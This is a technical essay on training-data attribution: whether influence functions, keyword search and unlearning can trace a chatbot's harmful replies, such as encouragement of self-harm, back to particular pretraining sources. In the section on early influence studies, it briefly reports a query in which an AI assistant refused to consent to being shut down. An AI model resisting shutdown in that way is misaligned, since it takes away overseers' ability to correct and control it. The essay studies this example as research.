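The datasets cover fictional authors (TOFU), medical questions (ChatDoctor), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), unsafe requests (BeaverTails) and multiple-choice questions about weapons and hacking (WMDP). Mo and colleagues compared DebugLM with methods that saw only the text of a reply, including a separate classifier with one billion parameters. On questions held back from training, the average rates of correct answers were:

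| Method | Information used | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Reply | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Sentence-BERT (similarity of meaning) | Reply | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| ROUGE-L (overlap of wording) | Reply | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| DebugLM | Question, reply and model's internal state | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| 1B classifier | Reply | 97.95% | 98.6% |

The classifier did best, although it had no access to the model that wrote the replies. It could succeed by learning to match medical advice to ChatDoctor and multiple-choice answers to WMDP. A method can therefore name the right dataset almost every time without any evidence about what caused the reply, so DebugLM's 95.9% isn't enough to establish that its tags reflect a cause.

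Qwen-3-8B answered 77.1% of the WMDP questions correctly before this training and 78.2% after it, so few of its correct answers came from the dataset. DebugLM still attached the WMDP tag to 100% of its replies, and the benchmark counted every tag as correct because a tag only has to name the dataset the question belongs to.

Mo and colleagues reply that DebugLM kept a high success rate when they changed the ChatDoctor and TruthfulQA questions to multiple choice with two options and told the model to answer with a single letter. The other methods' success rates fell to nearly zero on TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that DebugLM traces knowledge inside the model and doesn't depend on surface style.

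The test does rule out that DebugLM depends on the wording of the reply. But DebugLM also had the question, while the other methods had only a one-letter reply, and a medical question points to ChatDoctor however the model answers it. Giving the classifier the questions too would make the comparison fairer. DebugLM was also right every time on newly written questions about TOFU's fictional authors, but the example in the paper still names the author, who exists only in that dataset. To test whether ChatDoctor caused the model's medical answers, the researchers would have to retrain the model without it and see whether those answers changed.

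DebugLM's tags also cover only fine-tuning data. If a model had learned from a forum during pretraining to approve of self-harm, none of the five tags would be right, and a harmful reply would probably get the BeaverTails tag because it resembles the examples in that dataset.

### What a match with a forum is worth

A match with a forum doesn't rule out other sources, because phrases of despair and approval also occur elsewhere, even in clinical transcripts. The same problem arises with eating disorders. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) notes that online communities often write about calorie counting and fasting routines, and argues that models trained on web text may reproduce such habits as ordinary advice. But diet magazines and fitness blogs also contain calorie counts and fasting plans, so the advice could come from them too.

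Short matches between a chatbot's reply and a document are close to worthless as evidence that the reply came from that document. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando et al., 2024) compared chatbot replies to harmless prompts with ten terabytes of web text. Almost every reply, and almost every text written by a person, contained a stretch of 30 characters (about six words) that also occurred online. Even some 50-character matches were common idioms. Only about 2.5% of the replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. When the models wrote news articles about events after their training data ended, the share of matching text was still about half that for earlier events.

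A harmful reply may also have no informative match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found little overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference. The approval in a self-harm reply can be just as short, so it may also have few matching tokens.

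A verbatim match is strong evidence when the wording is rare and nearly all its occurrences come from one place. Suppose a phrase occurs on 40,000 pages of a corpus, and 200 of them (0.5%) are from a particular forum. A match on that phrase is almost no evidence that the model learned it from the forum. But if a piece of slang occurs on 300 pages and 285 of them (95%) are from the forum, the model very probably learned it there. A long copied passage is good evidence for the same reason, though mirror sites and near-copies may make it unclear which page the model learned from.

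The investigator must first check that the user did not introduce the phrase. Aerni and colleagues subtract any overlap with the prompt before they count a match, but OLMoTrace's procedure has no such step.

Even a nonsense phrase can be hard to trace to a specific page. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that apparently arose once from badly scanned columns of text and again from a mistranslation of Farsi. GPT-3 completed extracts from the scanned papers with the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Snoswell and colleagues compared what was known of the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source, but they could not determine which of its pages the models had learned the phrase from.

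Shared forum slang also shows only a match in vocabulary, because a model could learn a term from a pro-suicide forum and use it in a reply that urges someone to stay alive.

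## Influence functions tested at pretraining scale

An influence function, unlike a keyword search, uses the model's gradients, so in principle it can distinguish a forum page that changed the model from one that only uses similar words. But for large models, researchers have to approximate the formula heavily. Until November 2026, nobody had systematically tested the scores by removing text from a pretraining corpus and retraining.

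### Making the formula affordable

Computing the inverse Hessian and the gradients of the documents both take a lot of compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) reduced both enough to score training text for a model with 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way had 300 million.

For the Hessian they used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and a refinement of it, EK-FAC. K-FAC treats the layers of the model as independent, which breaks the Hessian into one block per layer. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, so its block alone has about four million billion entries. Each weight's gradient is the signal coming in through its input multiplied by the error signal coming back through its output. K-FAC assumes that these two kinds of signal vary independently,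 and replaces the block with two much smaller tables. Table A describes how the 4,000 inputs vary together, and table S does the same for the 16,000 error signals. Together they have 272 million entries. If V is a gradient for this layer, arranged with a row for each output and a column for each input, then

H⁻¹ applied to V ≈ S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

and a computer has to invert only the two small tables.

EK-FAC keeps the directions in weight space that K-FAC finds, but measures the curvature along each one from the model's gradients. It then adds a small constant, called damping, to each curvature value so that nearly flat directions do not produce enormous scores.

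These changes make the calculation possible, but the score now estimates how the finished model would shift if it had to fit a document slightly better while its parameters and outputs stayed close to their present values. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining the model without the document. Grosse and colleagues tested how well EK-FAC approximates this shift in several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC did about as well as a standard method that is far slower. They did not retrain a language model without its high-scoring documents, so their test supports the approximation but not any claim about the effect of removing documents.

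Computing a gradient for every document takes as much computation as pretraining, and a simple search would repeat that computation for each reply. One shortcut is to score only the 10,000 sequences that share the most keywords with the reply, but this reintroduces the bias of keyword search. Grosse and colleagues also compressed the gradients of their queries so that hundreds fitted in memory at once. They could then compare each document gradient with all of those queries before discarding it. They still scanned only a fraction of the corpus, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. A forum that supplied 0.001% of the corpus would contribute about 100 of those sequences, and an investigator would have to judge the whole forum by them.

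Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored an entire corpus with a method called TrackStar, which compresses the document gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random table that reduces up to 8 billion numbers to 65,536. A random projection of this kind roughly preserves the angles between gradients, so two texts that push the model in similar directions still have similar compressed gradients. TrackStar also scales down the components that are large for nearly every text, which serves as its correction for curvature, and stretches or shrinks each result to length one. The score is then

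score(z, q) = G(z) · G(q)

where G(z) and G(q) are the processed gradients of the document and the query. The program computes G(z) once for each document and can reuse it for any later query. For the 365 million passages of C4, the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

A simpler version of the method that didn't scale gradients to length one ranked long, irrelevant passages near the top because their gradients were large. It put a passage stating the right fact in the top ten for only 1.5% of queries, and adding the scaling raised this to 39.3%.

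### What the early studies found

Influence was uneven but not concentrated in a few texts. In a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence made the whole reply about 2.7 times as probable. For the eight queries they plotted, no sequence scored above 1, and sequences rarely scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an increase of about 11% in the reply's probability.

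The most influential training sequences differed with model size. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated, and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was imitating similar behaviour in its training text. By the same reasoning, the pages that most influenced a large model's encouragement of self-harm might include scenes from novels as well as forum threads.

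A training sequence had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. Forum threads have this order because the despairing post comes before the responses.

The study provides little evidence about finished assistants. Many of the replies came from an assistant larger than any of the four models, and the influence calculations covered only pretrained models. Grosse and colleagues say their results help explain how a reply became part of the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), but not why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

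In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Their setup was a little closer to a chatbot because they computed the gradients of the replies using versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. They computed the document gradients and the curvature using the base models. This assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the relevant curvature, and it ignores anything the model learned from the fine-tuning data.

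They ranked 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which had to answer more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some of the answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The high-scoring documents instead showed how to do the same kind of calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, for instance, these documents included code and formulas for slopes, and a document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others.

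A habit of answering despair with approval is arguably more like a procedure than a fact, because the model applies it to messages it has never seen. If it works as a procedure does, it would come from many documents that each contribute very little. Ruis and colleagues also consider the opposite explanation, that the most influential documents were so rare that their sample missed them. They think this is unlikely for simple arithmetic, but it would be a serious possibility if the influential documents came from a small forum.

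Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on C4 alone. They had no sampling problem and compared TrackStar directly with BM25 on 5,415 facts. For each fact, they divided one by the rank of the first passage that stated it (1 for first place, 0.25 for fourth), then averaged the results over all the facts. BM25 scored 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. BM25 ranked such a passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%.

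TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding passages that changed the model. Chang and colleagues took one extra training step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. It rose by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90%, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

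This comparison favours TrackStar because the test comes close to measuring the quantity that TrackStar estimates. TrackStar selects passages whose gradients line up with the query's, and a training step on a passage moves the model along that passage's gradient. The test does not show that the model would have failed to learn the fact without those passages. Chang and colleagues used the extra training step because retraining an 8-billion-parameter model for each test would have taken too much compute.

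Many of TrackStar's top passages supported an answer without stating it. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor whose first name was also Alemayehu. The model may have been guessing the place from the name. Other passages looked like noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

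### A test with known answers

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the missing test in November 2026. They trained models with and without sentences that had a chosen property, confirmed which abilities disappeared, and then tested whether influence functions would identify the removed sentences. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, mostly from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

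Four of the properties were patterns of English grammar:

- the quantifiers that can follow "there are", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars";
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself";
- the word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?";
- words such as "anymore" that need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore".

Random guessing between the two sentences of a pair would score 50%. Filtering clearly affected three of the patterns. For "anymore" and similar words, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, and for the questions it fell from 58.7% to 44.5%. Accuracy on the "there are" pattern stayed well above chance, possibly because the filter had missed some examples. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore traced only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

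They compared three ways of handling curvature: K-FAC, TrackStar, and GradSim, which leaves the correction out. Each method scored 5 million sentences from the corpus. For every sentence, the researchers subtracted its influence on the incorrect version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct one, which cancels much of what the two versions have in common. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. The results for the models trained on about 5 billion tokens were:

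| Property | Best influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about the same |
| "Anymore" and similar words | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

K-FAC was the best of the three methods on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was the best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. The scores carry information, since sentences with a property had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus in most of the comparisons. But seven of the top ten sentences for a reflexive pronoun were not the source.

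BM25 gets a perfect score because the pattern depends on a particular word. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting the second sentence's keyword score from the first's leaves a search for "himself".

The subtraction also requires a wrong version of each sentence. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version alone, the results for "there are", questions and facts were similar to those with the subtraction. For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", the method worked only with the subtraction.

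### Facts that survived removal

The facts came from a set of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. They limited the test to facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. For each fact the full model knew, they deleted every sentence they could find with both names, and sentences with only one of them if that name was not too common.

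Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The drops are small because gains partly offset larger losses. On Common Corpus, the full model got 113 of the 601 eligible facts right. The filtered model lost 52 of those but kept 61, more than half, without the sentences that stated them. It also gained about 30 facts that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by competition between answers: once "Warsaw" is missing from the data, it no longer outranks "Prague" when the question is about the Czech Republic. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 facts out of about 660.

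Similarly, removing a forum from the pretraining data might barely change the overall rate of harmful replies while substantially changing the model's answers to individual prompts.

### What else scored highly

Most of the high-scoring sentences without the grammatical property had a related property. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help, because it also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For "I'm not playing anymore", the model could learn from sentences with a negative but no "anymore", or with "anymore" but no negative. Such sentences may well have helped the model, but they don't contain the pattern the investigator was looking for, so whether they count as errors depends on the purpose of the search.

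The results for facts are harder to defend. Sindlinger and colleagues sorted the top ten sentences that K-FAC chose for the Wikipedia model, using categories that can overlap:

- 66% mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France;
- 22% had no proper verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23.", though most of these mentioned a correct name;
- 19% mentioned both names.

A few sentences gave the same relation for a different subject, such as the capital of Germany in answer to a question about France. The verbless fragments probably ranked high because TrackStar had to scale every gradient to length one. After that scaling, a single mention of Buenos Aires accounts for most of a very short text's gradient but only a little of a long one's.

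For a self-harm reply, the equivalent of a sentence with only one name would be a page that mentions suicide without approving of it, or one that approves warmly of something else. An investigator who took a high score as proof would then blame a news site or a support forum. Sindlinger and colleagues warn more generally that influence functions may misidentify the data behind a behaviour and lead to "unfair compensation, unwarranted blame", or the removal of harmless text.

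Their experiment also has limits. The models were small, and earlier work suggests that larger ones draw on more abstract similarities. The researchers scored only a sample of the corpus and trained each model once. They also chose properties that seemed likely to depend on specific sentences, so influence functions were more likely to succeed in this test than they would be with most behaviours.

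### Harmful examples and harmless look-alikes

None of these pretraining studies traced harmful advice. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, where researchers can plant a few harmful examples and know where they are. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary dialogues. Each method then ranked the training examples by their influence on a separate set of unsafe prompts and replies.

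In a harder version, the ordinary dialogues also included safe replies to dangerous requests, such as refusals. These look-alikes pose nearly the same problem as support forums in a web corpus, which differ from pro-suicide forums mainly in their replies. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A score of 1 means every unsafe example ranked above every safe one, and a random ranking would score about 0.01.

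| Method | What it uses | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Gradients and curvature | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| LESS | Similarity of gradients | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Rep-Sim | Similarity of internal activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard | Safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods became much less accurate when the look-alikes were present, while the classifiers lost almost no accuracy. Jiao and colleagues found that the attribution methods flagged many of the refusals as unsafe, which they explained by the similarity in style. The methods would probably make the same mistake with a support forum.

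The classifiers judge only whether a training example is harmful, so they are not better at finding causes. They score well on the benchmark because it counts harmful examples as correct answers whether or not they affected the model. Flagging a refusal to a dangerous request always counts as an error, even though the refusal could influence how the model handles such requests. A classifier is the better tool for developers who want to clean a dataset.

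Jiao and colleagues tested several methods by removing the top 30 examples each one flagged and retraining the model. Removing the examples chosen by LESS made the model safer, so attribution can find fine-tuning examples that matter as a group. But harmful examples made up as much as 1% of that dataset, about a thousand times the hypothetical forum's share of a web corpus.

Influence functions did much worse in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data that included harmful examples, after which the models gave harmful replies to nearly every test prompt. Only 0.1% to 3.5% of the top ten examples found by a standard influence function were harmful, compared with at least 90% for LESS. The researchers' own method, which compares the model's internal activations and how they would need to change,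 reached at least 99%. But the harmful examples stood out from an otherwise harmless dataset, so the result does not show how well the method would work when examples look alike.

The same benchmark from Jiao and colleagues qualifies BM25's win over TrackStar. They rewrote the supporting facts so that the training text no longer shared key names with the questions, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google. On Llama-3.2-1B, BM25 then scored 0.683 on Chang and colleagues' measure, and EK-FAC scored 0.881. A reply that encourages self-harm may share no distinctive words with its source, so a low BM25 score for a forum would not rule that forum out.

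### Methods that disagree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, show that trying to confirm one method's high score with another will often fail. In November 2026, they compared 12 methods, using seven base models that they had fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models, and shared words. Each method scored the same 1,000 documents.

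Rankings from different families had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family were consistently right more than 75% of the time. Across families, the only pairs above 65% consisted of a method based on shared words and a text-comparison model, neither of which uses the model that wrote the reply.

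Even among gradient methods, the full rankings differed. The correlation between plain gradient similarity and a version corrected with the Hessian was negligible, although the scores from each could be used to predict the other's choices between two documents fairly well. Both results can hold because the prediction test fits a new rule for every query, and the rule can reverse the order. If two methods ranked documents in much the same order for one reply and in nearly the opposite order for another, the average correlation could be close to zero. A reversed order would be especially bad for someone tracing a harmful reply, since the pages that encouraged the reply in one ranking would be the ones that discouraged it in the other.

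Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. A plaintiff could do this to implicate a forum, or a developer to clear one. Choosing the method before seeing any scores would prevent this, but would not show that the method was right. Their study covers only 1,000 fine-tuning documents at a time, so the methods could agree better or worse at pretraining scale.

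### One corpus, many possible models

Influence scores, like removal effects, vary from one training run to the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional attribution methods ignore this, and proposes predicting how a change in the data would alter the distribution of outputs over possible training runs.

The distribution can change while the average stays the same. Suppose ten models trained without a forum all give harmful replies to 0.10% of prompts. With the forum, nine of them give harmful replies to 0.05% and the tenth to 0.55%. The average is 0.10% in both cases, so by that measure the forum has no effect, but a developer who trains only one model might get the one at 0.55%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that their approach can find training examples that change the distribution drastically without necessarily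 changing its mean.

Their work also improves the theory behind influence functions. They derive the formula by following the steps of training, without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped, as the classical derivation requires. This helps explain why the scores can be informative for neural networks. The new derivation does not remove the errors that come from approximating the Hessian, and a score from one finished model is still only a partial guide to what other training runs would do.

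Some newer methods follow the training process much more closely. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) predicts how a model's output will change if it is retrained without a random part of its training data. For small removals, its predictions had a correlation close to 1 with the actual results, while the methods it was compared with often stayed below 0.4. Its accuracy declined as the removals grew from 1% of the data to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the full dataset and the true effect is nonlinear.

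*MAGIC*'s linear estimates may fail sooner when a forum is removed than when a random 1% of the data is removed, although a forum is far smaller than 1% of a web corpus and its size should suit the method. A random 1% contains a little of everything, so removing it leaves plenty of similar text behind, while removing a forum takes out a whole cluster of similar pages at once.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. Methods of this type work backwards through the entire training run to find how each document affected one output, and must repeat this for each output. Sindlinger and colleagues left *MAGIC* out of their comparison because it does not scale well to many queries. Measuring a tendency takes thousands of replies, and for a commercial chatbot even a single backward pass through pretraining would be a very large computation.

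### Why a tendency is harder to trace than a pattern

A program can find nearly every reflexive pronoun in a corpus, because there are only a few such words and a parser can label their role in a sentence. Approval of self-harm is much harder to find reliably. A filter that judges each sentence separately would miss short, friendly replies that are harmful only because they answer a suicidal post. Removing every thread about suicide would also remove the replies that urge people to wait.

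The contrast that made some of the grammatical tests work is also hard to reproduce. "Himself" can be swapped for "herself" without changing the rest of the sentence, but an encouraging reply and a discouraging one usually differ in most of their words. Subtracting their scores therefore leaves differences in length, vocabulary and formality as well as attitude. An investigator could shorten both replies to a single word, "yes" or "no", after the same user message, but the scores would then reflect everything that taught the model when to say "yes", including many conversations unrelated to self-harm.

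Without a good contrast, the influence scores reflect whatever is most prominent in the reply. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kowal and colleagues that the usual scores pick out text about a query's general concepts instead of the specific trait under investigation. In a conversation about suicide, those concepts would be despair, death and comfort, which both pro-suicide forums and support forums discuss.

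A model's style also seems to be influenced by a wider range of training text than the facts it states. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in small GPT-2-type models, one trained on Wikipedia and one on old books from Project Gutenberg. The researchers train one copy of the model to make a generated text more probable and another to make it less probable, then look for the training passages whose probability differs most between the copies.

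Berdoz and colleagues tested each selection by taking one training step on the chosen passages and measuring how much the probability of the generated text changed, in either direction. For Wikipedia, the top passage changed it by 134% and the top 20 by 77%. For the books, the top passage changed it by 98% and the top 20 by 471%. They conclude that stylistic influence usually comes from many passages rather than one. They also retrained the book model without the highest-ranked passages for four generated texts. Removing the passages their method chose made those texts harder for the model to predict than removing those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar. This check was small, with four texts and a corpus of 2 million tokens, but it measured the effect of actually removing passages from the training data.

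A tendency to encourage self-harm is broader than the style of one generated passage, since it covers replies to many users in different situations. A forum's pages could each slightly influence all of those replies without ranking in the top ten for any of them. An investigator who read only the highest-ranked documents would then miss the forum, even if its pages together had a substantial effect.

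## Scoring whole regions of a corpus in OLMo 3

Averaging the influence scores of a forum's pages is one way to look for forums whose individual pages have only a slight influence. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, averaged scores over whole regions of OLMo 3's pretraining data to learn which kinds of writing support social reasoning. They did not study harmful replies, and their regions are far larger than a forum. Even so, this is the closest any published study has come to tracing a behaviour to a community.

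### Sorting and scoring the pages

After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 1.26 billion documents. They ran WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that label pages by topic and format, on the 1.1 billion that came from Common Crawl or PDFs. Combining 24 topics (such as Health) with 24 formats (such as Q&A Forum) gave 576 bins. They drew 10,000 documents at random from each bin, or took the whole bin if it had fewer, for a total of 5.68 million.

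The samples are equal in size because the largest bin has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, and a proportional sample would have left many bins with too few pages to measure. A bin's average therefore describes the effect of a typical page from that region, not the region's total contribution.

The researchers scored every sampled document with TrackStar, the gradient method that Chang and colleagues developed, against four multiple-choice tests:

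- SocialIQA, on people's motives and feelings in everyday situations;
- the social science questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions;
- the science and mathematics questions in MMLU (MMLU STEM);
- ARC-Challenge, on school science problems that require some reasoning.

They averaged the gradients of all the questions in a test before making the comparison with the documents, so each score applies to the whole test. Averaging would also help trace the encouragement of self-harm, because the average gradient of many harmful replies reflects the chatbot's tendency better than the gradient of one reply does.

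Averaging over documents reduces noise. If the scores within a bin have a standard deviation of s, and n pages have independent errors, then

standard error of the bin's average = s / √n

Averaging over 10,000 pages reduces the error to a hundredth of that in a single score, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects many pages in the same way. If a method overrates short pages, for example, a bin full of short pages will still score too high.

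Matlin and colleagues computed the document gradients on the base model, because pretraining on those documents produced its parameters. They computed the query gradients on the instruction-tuned model, which follows the test prompts more reliably. They also took the curvature correction from the base model, as Ruis and colleagues did.

The whole project took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip, or just over four years on one chip. Sorting the pages took 8,000 of these hours, computing the document gradients 20,000 and the unlearning experiments 6,000. At the same rate, gradients for all 1.26 billion documents would take about 4.4 million hours. New questions take much less time, because the document gradients are reusable and computing the query gradients took only about 20 hours. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the data page for the study, the stored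 document gradients are public. Other researchers could therefore score replies that encourage self-harm against the same 5.68 million documents.

### Which regions supported social reasoning

The bins that helped with SocialIQA mostly differed from those that helped with the other tests. Across the 576 bins, scores for SocialIQA had a correlation of 0.22 with scores for ARC-Challenge, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.06 with the MMLU social science questions. Working out how a person will react seems to depend on different text from knowing facts about society.

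The other three tests correlated much more strongly with one another. Matlin and colleagues put these correlations at 0.76 to 0.86 in one passage and 0.53 to 0.86 in another. The wider range is probably correct, because they also report that the average correlation among the three tests is 0.52 higher than SocialIQA's average correlation with them (about 0.12). That implies an average of about 0.64, which is impossible if all three correlations are at least 0.76.

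The top bin for SocialIQA was, surprisingly, pages about literature in the format of customer support. Its average score was 16 standard deviations above the typical bin's, but on the other three tests it was 1.9 to 7.3 standard deviations below. The pages average 245 words and are mostly short questions and answers of the kind that book clubs use. They contain a lot of dialogue and often address the reader as "you". Short length alone can't explain the high score, because cut-off pages are usually even shorter and scored below average on SocialIQA.

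This bin has only about 34,000 documents, or 0.003% of the pages the researchers sorted. WebOrganizer's format classifier is right about 92% of the time, and because this category is so rare, much of the bin could be pages of other kinds that were occasionally misclassified. The label "customer support" may therefore be a poor description of what the pages have in common. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by how much text they contained, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from technical writing and tutorials, which are much more common.

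Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) describes SocialIQA as relying heavily on narrative and interpersonal writing, but only ten of the top 20 bins were conversational or personal, including questions and answers about social life. The other ten were documentation, legal notices, tables and similar material. Industrial documentation ranked second, though it is unlikely to teach a model much about feelings. The same bin ranked first for the other three tests, so it may help with something all four have in common, such as choosing between listed answers.

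A map of self-harm encouragement could be just as hard to interpret. A high average for health forums might reflect either approval of suicide or the short, informal, second-person style that pro-suicide and support forums share.

### Forgetting the high-scoring pages

To test whether the scores had found text that mattered, the researchers used unlearning, which means further training that tries to make a finished model behave as if it had not seen certain documents. Their algorithm combines two gradients:

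g = g(retain) / ‖g(retain)‖ − g(forget) / ‖g(forget)‖

The forget gradient comes from the pages to be unlearned, and the retain gradient comes from a broad sample of other topics. A step against g makes the model worse at predicting the forget pages and better at predicting the retain sample. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps either from dominating. Training changes only a small set of added parameters and normally stops when the model predicts the forget pages as badly as the original model predicted scrambled versions of them.

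For each of the 24 topics and each test, one copy of the base model unlearned the 200 pages with the highest influence on that test, and another copy unlearned random pages from the same topic. Repeating this with three random seeds gave 72 pairs per test. The table shows how much more accuracy the models lost from unlearning the high-influence pages than from unlearning the random ones.

| Test | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss, in points | 95% interval |
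|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social science | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the SocialIQA result is clear. It remains statistically significant when the three runs for each topic count as one observation, while the weak MMLU STEM result does not. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the high-scoring pages hurt performance slightly less than unlearning random ones.

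The June version of the paper describes the random sets as equal in size to the high-scoring sets, but HCAI-Lab gives 1,000 random pages against 200 high-scoring ones. If HCAI-Lab's figures are right, the SocialIQA result may be more impressive, since 200 high-scoring pages did more damage than 1,000 random ones. The weak and negative results would be harder to interpret, because the extra pages could have increased the damage in the random condition.

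The comparison shows that influence scores can pick out the more important pages within a topic, at least for SocialIQA. It doesn't show that the model depends most on the highest-scoring topics. It also doesn't test the literature and customer support bin, because the researchers unlearned pages by topic rather than by the smaller bins.

The evidence on whole topics is less encouraging. Industrial pages included the top bin for both MMLU tests, but unlearning them did little damage to either. In a larger experiment with 2,000 pages per topic, unlearning random pages from across the corpus hurt SocialIQA performance about as much as unlearning a typical topic, or somewhat more. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the unlearning procedure itself.

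Influence scores and the effects of unlearning disagreed most clearly on ToMBench, a test of how well a model understands what other people think and mean. Matlin and colleagues used three of its parts, which cover hints, social blunders and stories with non-literal speech. Unlearning pages about social life lowered accuracy on their main measure by 12.3 points after subtracting the effect of a control (95% interval 3.8 to 20.8), while unlearning science pages had almost no effect. Social life did the most damage of the 24 topics when unlearned, but its influence score was only middling, so an investigator who relied on influence alone would have overlooked it. Across all the topics, the correlation between the ranking by influence and the ranking by damage was about zero.

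### Two more models

The June version covered only OLMo 3. In a revision dated 3 August 2026, Matlin and colleagues added two other models with public training data, DCLM-Baseline-7B and Comma v0.1. They report that unlearning again selectively damaged the intended ability in both models, but that the map of helpful regions was specific to each model and its corpus.

The maps should differ somewhat because Comma learned from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) lists research papers, government documents, old books and computer code among its 30 sources, a very different mixture from a web crawl. The maps could also differ because influence scores vary between training runs. Comparing two models trained on the same corpus would help separate these explanations. Until someone does that, a high score for a region in OLMo 3 is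 poor evidence about a commercial chatbot with a different, private corpus.

### Why influence doesn't add up over a group

Multiplying a region's average score by its number of pages is the same as adding up the individual scores, which ignores interactions between pages. For two threads, A and B, the actual relationship is

effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + interaction(A, B)

If A and B are near-copies, the sum of their individual effects underestimates the effect of removing both, because when only one is removed, the other makes up for it.

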